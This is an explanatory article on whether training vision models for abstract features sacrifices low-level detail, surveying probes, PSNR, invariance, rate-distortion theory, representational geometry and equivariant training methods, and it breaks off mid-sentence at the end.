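# Does training for abstract features cost AI models low-level detail?

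## What abstract and low-level features are, and how a tradeoff between them is measured

A neural network that processes images turns each picture into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Together, these vectors form the network's representation of the picture, and later parts of the system work from them instead of the pixels. The low-level features in a representation are those close to the raw input, such as the colour of a spot, the texture of a surface, or the exact position of an edge. Abstract features are properties shared by many pictures that look nothing alike, such as "contains an animal". In text, spelling is a low-level feature and the intention behind a request is an abstract one.

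Different tasks need different mixtures of abstract and low-level features. Naming a dog's breed takes mostly abstract features, while editing the same photograph to give the dog a new collar also takes a lot of low-level detail. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that use one encoder (a network that turns an input into vectors) for interpreting images and another for generating them, because engineers widely assumed that generation needed an encoder built for reconstructing pixels. The more general question is whether training that strengthens abstract features weakens low-level ones, and vice versa.

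### One photograph, layer by layer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a type of encoder that cuts an image into square patches. If the patches are 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of a dog on a lawn that is 224 pixels on each side becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix converts those values into one vector per patch, the patch token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also places an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and this vector doesn't correspond to any patch.

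The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described and 32 in the largest. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information from all the tokens into each one, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to what the token already held, so early information can survive to the last layer, but it may not. After the last layer, the class token serves as the summary vector for the photograph, and a classifier uses it to predict the label "dog".

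The 196 patch tokens are still there at that point. Dense tasks, which need an answer for each part of an image (such as its depth or which object it belongs to), typically use them. So even if the summary vector has lost the colour of the lawn, the last layer may not have.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) took a photograph much like this one and searched 100,000 images for its nearest neighbours at an early, a middle and a late layer of four models. At the early layers, the neighbours shared a green, natural background, often a lawn. At the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, frequently in the same position as the dog in the photograph. At the late layers of three of the models, they were all dogs, often of the same breed, but the pose and background began to vary.

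*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger labelling effort. It split the vectors at every layer of three vision transformers into simpler components and labelled about 6,600 of them by hand. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, while object parts and whole objects dominated the late ones. One component in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. Another, in layer 5, responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals, even when they look very different.

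Later layers tend to hold more abstract features, but not always. OpenAI trained iGPT, the fourth model in the dog search, to predict an image pixel by pixel. It grouped images by meaning best in its middle layers and largely stopped doing so in later ones. In most of the models in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), information about which side of an edge is the object also peaks in the middle layers.

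### What training rewards

iGPT differs from the others partly because its training rewarded something different. Most of the evidence on the tradeoff compares five families of training objective.

The oldest objective uses class labels. A person labels each photograph, and training adjusts the network's weights until its final vector yields that label. Once the network predicts the label correctly, the objective does not reward it for also retaining details such as the colour of a lawn.

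Another family of methods matches two altered views of an image. An algorithm crops the dog photograph in two ways, shifts the colours of each copy, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. This directly trains the network for invariance, meaning that the representation stays the same when the image changes. The designer's choice of alterations determines which details training encourages the network to drop.

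Another method trains a student network to predict a teacher network's features. The student receives a cropped or partly hidden image and predicts the feature vectors that the teacher produces from a fuller view. The teacher is often a slowly updated average of the student. Meta's DINOv2 is a prominent example. Some of its targets correspond to single patches of the image, so its training also rewards local information.

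The most literal training objective is to reconstruct pixels. The network fills in hidden patches, predicts the next pixel as iGPT does, or compresses the image into a code and rebuilds it. Every pixel counts towards the score, even if it doesn't matter to what the picture shows.

Finally, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP 2 learn by matching images to captions. This method trains an image encoder and a text encoder together until each photograph's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Captions rarely include details such as the exact position of a paw, so the objective does little directly to make the network record them. Encoders trained mainly to capture what an image shows, whether with captions or another method, are called semantic encoders.

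The objectives do seem to affect how models represent images. Mahaut and Baroni found that, in the late layers, the two label-trained models organised images much less by colour, texture and edges than DINOv2 and iGPT did. But DINOv2 and iGPT each had more than a billion parameters, while the label-trained models had about a third of a billion or fewer, so the comparison cannot show that the objective alone caused the difference.

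### Probes, and three different claims about lost detail

Nearest neighbours give only a rough impression. The standard instrument is the probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects its vectors $h$ for many images, and trains a small model on them. A linear probe has the form

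$$\hat{z} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, for instance "green lawn" or "brown lawn". The probe's score on new images is the property's linear decodability.

If the probe for lawn colour does badly, saying that the encoder has "lost" the colour could mean at least three things.

The representation may lack the colour of the lawn. If photographs that differ only in that colour produce exactly the same vector, no readout (whatever extracts an answer from the representation) can tell them apart.

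The colour may instead be present but hard to decode. For example, two numbers in the vector might each be +1 or −1, with the lawn green when they match and brown when they differ. The vector then fully determines the colour, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a small nonlinear probe can get all four. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the colour is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) follows Belinkov on this point.

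Alternatively, a probe may decode the colour easily even though the model's answers do not depend on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports what looks like such a case, in a task with about fifty candidate answers. When a language model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time.

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, helps to separate how much information a layer contains from how easily a probe can read it. Each layer computes its tokens only from the previous layer's tokens, so no layer taken as a whole can contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it. Yet linear probes for object category become much more accurate with depth, rising from 12.8% at the start of the encoder to 86.3% at the end in Tong and colleagues' test of SigLIP 2. The later layers cannot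 have added information about the category, so they must have made it easier to read. Similarly, when a probe's score for a low-level feature falls, the network could have destroyed the detail or only stored it in a form that is harder to read. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) found that, inside two models that handle images and text, the share of directions that respond to particular objects fell in the middle layers and then rose again, so the middle layers had not discarded all of the object information.

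A sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself or memorise its training examples, so its success reveals little about the encoder. Belinkov describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The difference, called selectivity, tends to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones. Many studies also run the probe on an untrained network for comparison, because it can recover a surprising amount even from random features.

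Testing use requires intervention. One method in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, deletes the direction $w$ that the probe found,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and then reruns the rest of the model. If the answers get worse, the model was probably relying on that information, although the deletion may have damaged other things as well. If the answers stay the same, the matter is still open, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Nor does a wrong answer prove that information went missing on the way out. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always picks option zero while its score for the other option reveals the right answer every time.

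### PSNR

Probes test one property at a time. To measure low-level detail in bulk, researchers often train a decoder to rebuild the image from the encoder's vectors and compare the result with the original. The usual score is PSNR, peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. With $x_i$ for the original pixel values, $\hat{x}_i$ for the rebuilt ones, $n$ for the number of values and $M$ for the largest value a pixel can take,

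$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means the reconstructed image is closer to the original, and each 10 dB increase means a tenfold drop in mean squared error. When pixel values run from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 25 per value, and 30 dB to about 8.

The formula treats every pixel as independent and equally important, but people don't see images that way. Blur is the classic problem. It looks bad but adds little squared error, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues pointed out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). A slight blur can even improve the score, and in one test in *Elastic3D* (2025) it raised PSNR by 0.4 dB. A small shift does little harm to how an image looks but can add a lot of squared error. *Residual Motion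 Splatting for Continuous Space-Time Video Super-Resolution* (2026) compares two methods on footage of a passing bus. The visibly sharper output scored 15.3–20.0 dB and the blurrier one 17.8–21.3 dB, but the sharper frames were 4–6 pixels out of place. After the researchers aligned both outputs with the original as closely as they could, the sharper one scored 26.9–28.3 dB and the blurrier one 20.5–24.8 dB.

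PSNR is also a poor measure of small details that matter. If a decoder erases an 8-by-8-pixel traffic light from a 224-by-224 image, with an error of half the full range at each of those pixels, and reproduces every other pixel exactly, the score is still about 35 dB.

Perceptual fidelity, meaning how well a model preserves the differences that people notice, therefore needs its own measure. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them on which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. Distances between patches, computed from the internal features of trained networks, matched those judgments far better than PSNR did, even when the networks were trained only to classify objects. Untrained networks did much worse. This is an early sign that a network trained to classify can stay sensitive to fine visual differences, at least in its inner layers.

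When PSNR is used to evaluate an encoder, the score also depends on the decoder. Tong and colleagues report that PSNR for SigLIP 2 falls from 29.6 dB to 20.9 dB with depth, but they caution that a decoder trained on more or better-chosen images could recover part of the loss. A low PSNR, like a failed probe, therefore doesn't prove that the detail is missing from the encoder's features.

### Three kinds of robustness

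Some researchers are less interested in whether a model retains detail than in whether it still performs well when the detail changes. This is called robustness, a term with several meanings, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measures three of them separately. Corruption robustness means handling ordinary damage, such as JPEG compression or altered contrast. Adversarial robustness means handling small changes that an attacker computes to make the model fail. Robustness to distribution shift means handling new images of a different kind from the training set, such as sketches or silhouettes of familiar objects.

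All three scores are fractions of the model's accuracy on clean images, so one model can count as more robust than another even though it gets fewer of the damaged images right. For example, a model that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while one that drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.80. The same change in training can also raise one kind of robustness and lower another. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, training on a larger dataset improved corruption robustness but lowered the adversarial robustness of transformers.

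None of them measures how much detail a network retains. For example, a network that ignores colour altogether is robust to colour shifts, but it can't report the colour of a lawn.

### Frontiers and limits

Once each model has two scores, we still have to decide what counts as a tradeoff. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates. The figures below are invented.

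| Invented model | Classification accuracy (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 25 |
| C | 68 | 22 |

B beats C on both measures and so dominates it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so they form the frontier, and choosing between them means giving up either 10 points of accuracy or 5 dB. As C shows, a model with poor detail does not necessarily gain accuracy in return.

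Now suppose someone trains a model D that reaches 80% and 25 dB. D dominates all three, and the frontier shrinks to D alone. The old frontier was an accurate description of the models people had built, and it was never a limit on what they could build. To establish a limit one needs an argument that also covers models nobody has trained yet. (D would not prove that no limit exists, either. It might simply lie further out.)

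Researchers' results suggest three views of this tradeoff, though few researchers defend any of them as a general claim. The first is that the cost is unavoidable, because a representation of limited size that groups different images together must discard some of what distinguishes them. The second is that the cost comes from particular training recipes, and a better recipe would produce something like D. The third is that the kind of abstraction people use brings robustness, so a model that groups images as people do will also perform better on damaged or unfamiliar images.

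## The case that abstraction must cost detail

Three arguments support the view that training for abstract features must lose low-level detail. They are based on invariance, the limited capacity of a representation, and the geometry of codes that generalise. Each is valid but depends on a condition that real encoders meet only partly or not at all.

### Invariance

Let $f$ be an encoder and $t$ a change to an image, such as a shift in colour. The encoder is invariant to a set of changes if

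$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$ and every change $t$ in the set. Suppose someone picks one of these changes at random, applies it to the photograph of the dog on the lawn, and passes on only the resulting vector. The vector comes out the same whichever change they picked, so it carries no information at all about the choice. If one of the changes turns a green lawn brown, the lawn's colour is absent from the vector and not just hard to decode.

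Invariance is also a natural way to achieve abstraction. An encoder that produces the same vector for a dog in any light makes the dog easier to recognise, but the same invariance removes detail about the lighting.

The argument applies only to information that the changes alter. Shifting every hue in a photograph by the same amount preserves the difference between the dog's hue and the lawn's, so an encoder could be perfectly invariant to such shifts and still encode that the two colours differ.

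Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, measured this loss. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, with SimSiam, a method that matches altered views of an image. They varied how strongly the views could differ in colour between training runs, and estimated how much information the learned features carried about each image's colour histogram. Stronger colour changes left less colour information, and linear classifiers trained on the features became worse at recognising flowers and food, for which colour matters. They argued that ordinary training with labels creates the same pressure to discard this information, because the network has to give every altered copy of a photograph the same label.

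In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021), Ericsson and Gouk trained three copies of a larger network, each with a different set of image changes. The scores below are average cosine similarities between an image's features before and after a change, so a score of 1 means the change made no difference.

| Changes used in training | Rotation | Horizontal flip | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
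| Colour, greyscale and blur | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| All of these | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The model trained on crops and flips was better at estimating an object's colour, and the one trained on colour changes was better at estimating its pose. The model trained on everything, which was the standard method at the time, did comparatively badly on tasks that depend on pose.

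Ericsson and Gouk describe this as a tradeoff between the two kinds of invariance. The tradeoff looks mild for flips and hue, which the standard recipe included. The model trained on that full recipe came within 0.01 of the best score on flips and within 0.06 on hue. It fell far behind only on rotation, which none of the recipes included. The loss of detail is clearer, since each specialised model became insensitive to roughly the things its training varied.

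Their last experiment points to a gap in the argument. When they combined the features of the two specialised models, the result did well on every kind of task, including recognition. The combined features are not invariant to colour, because half of them respond to it, and they are not invariant to position either. Recognition apparently needs only part of the representation to be invariant, so the rest can record detail. Encoders with an extra pathway for detail rely on the same idea. However, Ericsson and Gouk needed two networks to do this, so keeping the detail took extra capacity.

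### The discarded projection head

The proof also requires exact invariance, which training only approximates. A hue similarity of 0.93 means the features still change when the hue does, and if they move in a consistent direction, a probe may be able to detect the change.

There is a further reason why the features can stay sensitive. In most methods that match altered views, the encoder's features pass through a small extra network, the projection head, and the training objective applies only to what comes out of it. After training, engineers strip the head away and use the features underneath, as *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes. If $g$ is the head, the objective rewards

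$$g(f(t(x))) \approx g(f(x)),$$

which $g$ can satisfy by dropping the colour itself. The encoder $f$ can then keep it. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) repeats this idea as a conjecture from earlier work, and tries to encourage the effect by supplying the head with a description of the colour change.

Later experiments mostly support the conjecture. *Deciphering the Projection Head* (2023) reports that the head's output is more invariant to the changes used in training than the encoder's features are, but less invariant to most other changes. In a small network trained on artificial data, *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) found a feature that had zero weight after the head but a clearly non-zero weight before it.

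Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, states the idea mathematically and measures the effect. If a smooth projection head is exactly invariant to small continuous changes, such as slight rotations, its output carries no local information about them, while the layer below still can. Chaudhry trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs and compared the vectors for rotated copies of the same image. Their mean squared spread fell from 0.0225 before the head to 0.0010 after it, a factor of about 22. Lack of space can't explain the drop, because the head's output had 2,048 numbers and the encoder's had only 512.

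But the head also made the object's class harder to read out. A linear probe for class scored 52.27% on the encoder's features and 37.55% on the head's output. Distances between classes shrank by a factor of 3.9, nearly as much as distances between rotated copies, which shrank by a factor of 4.8. So the layer with the strongest invariance was also worse at the abstract task, which doesn't fit a simple exchange of detail for abstraction. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) summarises several other studies that likewise found the best results after removing the head.

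The head doesn't fully protect the encoder either. Lee and colleagues measured colour in the features below the head, and those features still lost colour information as the training changes grew stronger, though the head probably reduced the loss.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues added a second small network that receives the features of both views and predicts how the views differ, for example in brightness or crop position. It can succeed only if the features record these properties. With this addition, the accuracy of the SimSiam model rose from 59.19% to 72.18% on flowers and from 33.99% to 41.58% on food. On CIFAR-10, a general set of small photographs, it rose slightly, from 82.35% to 82.76%. Lee and colleagues report that the addition barely interfered with the original objective. The gains were smaller for larger networks, and the addition made results worse in 2 of 22 tests of the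 two unsupervised methods, but in general the features could meet the invariance objective and still keep the detail.

Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, built the same principle into the main objective. Their encoder sees an altered image, and a second network, the predictor, has to predict the features of a less altered version. The predictor also receives a description of the alteration. This favours equivariance, meaning that the features change in a predictable way when the image changes:

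$$f(t(x)) = T_t(f(x)),$$

where $T_t$ is the matching change to the features. To test for it, Garrido and colleagues had the predictor pick out the correctly altered version of an image from 256 candidates. On a scale where 1 means that the right version always came first, the predictor scored about 0.8 with the description and 0.00 without it.

In this comparison, keeping detail still made the abstract properties harder to read with a linear probe. Features from an invariant version of the system did better with linear probes than features from the equivariant version. The equivariant features retained more about the input and gave the best results once the researchers had also trained the predictor on the new task.

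### A limited number of bits

The argument from invariance doesn't apply if an encoder stores the detail in another part of the representation. The second argument is based on the assumption that the representation has no room for it.

It comes from information theory. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, asks how few bits a code needs if the average error of the reconstruction has to stay below a limit. The number of bits is the rate, and the error is the distortion. Rate-distortion-classification theory adds a second limit, on how uncertain the class may be. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints*, define the smallest sufficient rate as

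$$R(D,C) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)} I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \quad H(S \mid \hat{X}) \le C.$$

Here $X$ is the original, $\hat{X}$ the reconstruction and $S$ the class. The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the original, $\Delta$ measures the distortion, and $H(S\mid\hat{X})$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains given only the reconstruction.

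A small example shows how the limits compete. Suppose an input has one class bit and three detail bits, all independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The code copies some of the bits exactly, and the decoder guesses the others and is wrong half the time.

| Bits copied | Class bit first: class error, detail bits wrong | Class bit last: class error, detail bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.0 |
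| 2 | 0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At every rate below four bits, a code that keeps the class gets half a detail bit more wrong on average than one that uses all its bits for detail. Cleverer codes can widen this gap. If a one-bit code sends the majority value of the three detail bits, and the decoder guesses that value for all three, only 0.75 of them are wrong on average, against 1.5 for a code that uses its one bit for the class. At four bits, the conflict disappears because the code can keep the class and all three detail bits.

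Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression*, prove a general version. Let $J$ be the best guess at the class that anyone could make from the original. A code that achieves the lowest possible class error needs a rate of

$$R(D) = H(J) + R'(D),$$

where $H(J)$ is the number of bits it takes to convey that guess and $R'(D)$ is what the code spends on detail within each class. The class comes first, and detail gets whatever is left.

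For a vision model with a thousand equally common classes, $H(J)$ is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. A summary vector of 768 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, has 12,288 bits, so the class takes up less than a thousandth of the space. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, at 8 bits per colour value, comes to about 1.2 million bits. A single summary vector will therefore usually have to leave out much of the photograph, whatever the training objective. But the 196 patch tokens, each the same size as the summary vector, have room for 2.4 million bits, twice as many as the raw photograph.

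These figures are upper limits, since a network can't make good use of every possible pattern of bits. Abstract content also includes much more than a class label, and a full description of a scene would take far more than 10 bits. Even so, the theorem gives little reason to expect a large conflict in the patch tokens. It gives a much stronger reason to expect one where a designer deliberately compresses the representation.

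Wang and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits to between about 5 and 10 bits each. Naming the digit takes up to 3.3 of those bits, a large share. At each fixed rate, higher classification accuracy often came with more distortion. At higher rates, accuracy and distortion both improved.

The size of the conflict also depends on how the class relates to the detail. Wang and colleagues derived exact formulas for two simple sources, a single random bit and a single Gaussian number, where the class variable is correlated with the source itself. In both cases, the rate needed to meet both limits is the larger of the two rates needed to meet each alone, so meeting the easier limit doesn't raise the rate. The four-bit example is at the opposite extreme, because its class bit carries no information about the details. Photographs fall in between. Knowing that a picture shows a dog rules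 out most colours of fur, so some of the bits used to encode the class also help with the reconstruction.

A general-purpose encoder has to serve many mixtures of tasks with one code, which can require extra bits. Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2026) derive upper and lower bounds on the number of extra bits for binary sources in *Rate-Distortion-Classification Representation Theory for Bernoulli Sources*.

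### Two proofs about realism

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) prove in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that no method can, in general, minimise class error, distortion and "perceptual difference" all at once. This seems to contradict a proof by Wang and colleagues that classification and perception need not conflict.

Both use "perception" to mean realism, or how closely the whole collection of reconstructed images resembles the collection of real ones. Realism is different from perceptual fidelity, because a decoder that replaced every dog photograph with a different real one could score perfectly on realism and class while losing everything else about the original.

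The results differ in what they assume about the input. Liu and colleagues study restoration, in which a method receives only a damaged copy $Y$ of the original $X$ and has to produce $\hat{X}$ from it. They define the lowest achievable class error for given limits on distortion and realism:

$$C(D,P) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid y)} \varepsilon(\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \quad d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \le P.$$

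They prove that this error never rises as the limits loosen. When the classifier is fixed in advance, they also prove that the error is a convex function of the limits, but they don't prove this for the best possible classifier of the restored images. The first result is weak, because loosening a limit can never raise the lowest achievable error, and a completely flat function would satisfy it too. Whether there is a conflict, and how sharp it is, depends on the particular signal and damage.

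In Wang and colleagues' setting, the encoder receives the undamaged original, bits are the only scarce resource, and any amount of distortion is allowed. For their binary and Gaussian sources, the bit rate then depends only on the classification limit, and requiring perfect realism does not raise it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in a toy example from earlier work on restoration. A signal comes from one of two overlapping Gaussian distributions, noise corrupts it, and the restorer multiplies the result by a number $a$. With noise of standard deviation 1, squared error is lowest at $a = 0.67$, classification error at 0.50 and the gap in realism at 0.81, so no single value of $a$ is best for all three. Without noise, all three are lowest at $a = 1$. They also found that if the level of distortion is fixed, classification and realism conflict even without noise,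 and that this conflict shrinks as the distortion decreases.

In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception-Classification Tradeoff*, Fang, Mota and colleagues (2023) prove a strict tradeoff between rate, distortion, realism and class error. Their proof also depends on scarcity, since it assumes that the code has fewer dimensions than the image and travels through a noisy channel. A vision encoder normally receives a clean image, so if these theorems apply to it, they do so because of the limited size or precision of its features.

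Liu and colleagues also prove a less prominent result that applies more directly to class labels. Processing a signal can destroy information without raising the lowest possible classification error, as long as it never gives the same output for inputs whose most likely classes differ. Training on class labels therefore allows an encoder to discard detail, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

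### The geometry of generalisation

The third argument is that arranging features to suit generalisation makes an encoder worse at keeping inputs distinct, even when it has plenty of capacity.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with four stimuli: a red triangle, a blue triangle, a red circle and a blue circle. The shape variable $s$ is $1$ for a triangle and $-1$ for a circle, and the colour variable $c$ is $1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. A code that stores only $(s, c)$ places the stimuli at the corners of a square. A linear probe trained to tell red triangles from red circles also works on blue ones, because the direction from circle to triangle is the same in both colours.

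Cross-condition generalisation is a probe's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, here the blue stimuli. Neuroscientists in this field call a property abstract when this accuracy is high. They are describing the format in which the property is represented, whereas a high-level property such as "animal" is abstract in content. In the square code, colour is abstract in their sense too.

No linear probe on the square can separate the red triangle and the blue circle from the other two stimuli, and the two numbers that encoded the lawn's colour had the same limitation. If we add a third number, the product $sc$, the four points $(s, c, sc)$ no longer lie in one plane, and a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two. Fascianelli and colleagues measure how well a representation allows such separations by its shattering dimensionality, which is the average accuracy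 of linear probes over all the ways of dividing the stimuli into two equal groups.

But a shape probe trained on the red shapes no longer generalises to the blue ones. The red triangle is now $(1, 1, 1)$ and the red circle is $(-1, 1, -1)$, so the probe adds the first and third numbers. That sum is 0 for both the blue triangle, $(1, -1, -1)$, and the blue circle, $(-1, -1, 1)$, so the probe can't separate them.

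The conflict is a matter of degree, however. Suppose the code stores the third number at a smaller scale, as $k \cdot sc$. The probe trained on red stimuli then gives the blue triangle a score of $1 - k^2$ and the blue circle a score of $-(1 - k^2)$. For any $k$ between 0 and 1, it classifies both correctly, and the third number still makes the awkward split possible. Noise is the only obstacle to having both. If $k$ is small, noise obscures the third number, and if $k$ is close to 1, noise makes the shape probe unreliable on blue stimuli.

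Animal data include examples of abstraction with and without an apparent loss of detail. Fascianelli and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that followed visually cued rules with equal accuracy. In one monkey, linear decoders could recover almost all of the 35 ways to split the task's eight conditions into two equal groups, and a few variables, including the shape of the cue, also generalised across conditions. In the other, the rule generalised best, and a linear decoder could not recover the cue's shape even while the cue was visible. The second monkey looks as if it gained abstraction at the expense of detail, but the evidence comes from only two animals and one brain region, and the shape may well have been available elsewhere in the brain. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that during high-frequency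 stimulation, cortical activity spread over more dimensions and generalisation got worse, as the argument predicts.

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of which details disappear. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained networks on inputs that mixed five underlying variables, which they illustrate with the colour and shape of berries, in a code of nearly 200 dimensions. After training on a single yes-or-no task, the network's representation collapsed onto one line, which was enough for that task. After training on ten tasks that drew on random mixtures of the variables, the network represented all five in a largely abstract format and dropped most of the original dimensions. A linear probe can no longer separate arbitrary combinations of the variables in such a code, but the code can keep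 a variable such as colour if some of the training tasks depend on it.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the geometric argument in *Bound by semanticity*. A model receives two items and then a third, the probe. In the generalisation task, the model has to pick whichever of the two items is closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the two items, and the model has to pick that item. The theory assumes that the model treats inputs within some distance of each other as similar and cannot compare inputs that are further apart.

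Let $b$ be the share of all inputs that fall within that distance of a typical one. In the generalisation task, exactly one of the two items is in range with probability $2b(1-b)$, and the model then answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses. In the identification task, the matching item is always in range, so the model has to guess only if the other item is in range as well. If $b$ is the same everywhere, the probabilities of a correct answer are

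$$p_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2, \qquad p_{\text{id}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}b.$$

When $b$ is close to 0, identification is perfect and generalisation is at chance. When $b$ reaches 0.5, both are at 75%. Above 0.5 both get worse, so they trade off only below it. The penalty grows with the number of items. With ten items and $b = 0.5$, identification falls to about 20%.

Nurisso and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in an image network that they trained further on photographs of birds. As they put more weight on judging which of two species was more closely related to a third, the network got better at that judgement and worse at identifying species. Both tasks concern species, so the experiment shows coarse categories displacing fine ones but doesn't test low-level features such as colour or position. They also found that language models are less reliable at judging which of two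 birth years is closer to a third when the third is far from both. This supports the assumption of limited resolution but doesn't test the tradeoff.

In a neuroscience review, *The neural code of perceptual inference*, Shin (2026) calls the tradeoff between discrimination and generalisation "inherent to any categorization problem". Shin adds that a brain can move the boundary between categories as its needs change. Someone lost at night and looking for help may take any plausible shape for a person, while someone worried about wild animals will attend to the differences between a person's shape and an animal's. A system that can adjust its categories does not have to use the same compromise for every task.

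Nurisso and colleagues' law assumes that the model has limited resolution and does not build its representations by combining simpler parts. Without a limit on resolution, similarity keeps falling smoothly with distance and the model can compare even very faint similarities. A steeper fall then improves both scores and brings them towards 100%. The law arguably doesn't cover a code that stores shape and colour as separate numbers, as the square does, because such a code combines simpler parts.

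## The case that the cost comes from the training recipe

Another explanation is that networks have room for both abstract features and low-level detail, but their training objectives don't reward keeping the detail. *DC-SAE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports poor results when rebuilding images from a semantic encoder's features and attributes them to an "objective mismatch", because the encoder wasn't trained to make its features invertible. If this explanation is right, engineers should be able to change the objective, or the way an image enters the network, and recover the detail without weakening the abstract features.

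### Training features to track a change

Methods that match altered views of an image discard colour because it offers a shortcut. Devillers and Lefort (2022) explain in *EquiMod* that a network can often match two crops of a photograph by comparing their colour histograms, without learning anything about objects. Strong colour changes block this shortcut. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, these changes help recognition more than any other alteration, enough to outweigh the loss of colour information.

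EquiMod keeps the invariance objective and adds one for equivariance, or predictable change. The encoder processes both the original image and an altered copy, and a second projection head maps the outputs to vectors $z_o$ for the original and $z_t$ for the copy. A small predictor then uses $z_o$ and a description of the alteration, such as the crop's coordinates and the size of the hue shift, to produce $\hat{z}_t$, a prediction of $z_t$. Training moves $\hat{z}_t$ towards $z_t$ and away from the vectors of other images. As usual, engineers discard the head and the predictor after training.

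There is a way to cheat. If $z_t$ ignored the alteration, the predictor could simply copy $z_o$. Devillers and Lefort therefore measured how much closer the predictor's guess was than a copy would have been,

$$\text{sim}(z_t, \hat{z}_t) - \text{sim}(z_t, z_o),$$

where sim is cosine similarity. A result of zero would mean that the vectors were still invariant. On ImageNet the figure was high for colour changes, moderate for crops and blur, and low for horizontal flips and greyscale, so the network had learned to track most of the alterations but not all of them.

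They added EquiMod to three methods that match altered views and trained linear classifiers on the resulting features. The accuracies are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, with EquiMod | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with EquiMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 71.57 | 72.30 | 90.96 | 92.79 |
| BYOL | 74.03 | 73.22 | 90.44 | 91.57 |
| Barlow Twins | – | – | 86.94 | 88.87 |

Tracking the alterations with EquiMod improved object recognition in four of the five comparisons. It did not improve BYOL trained for 1,000 passes through ImageNet, although it did in shorter runs of 100 and 300 passes.

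It isn't obvious why tracking an alteration should help recognition at all, since the angle by which someone rotates a photograph has nothing to do with what the photograph shows. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, offer an explanation from statistics. Two independent causes become dependent once we know their joint effect. Let $A$ be the alteration, $C$ the object's class and $Z$ the features of the altered image. Then, in almost all cases,

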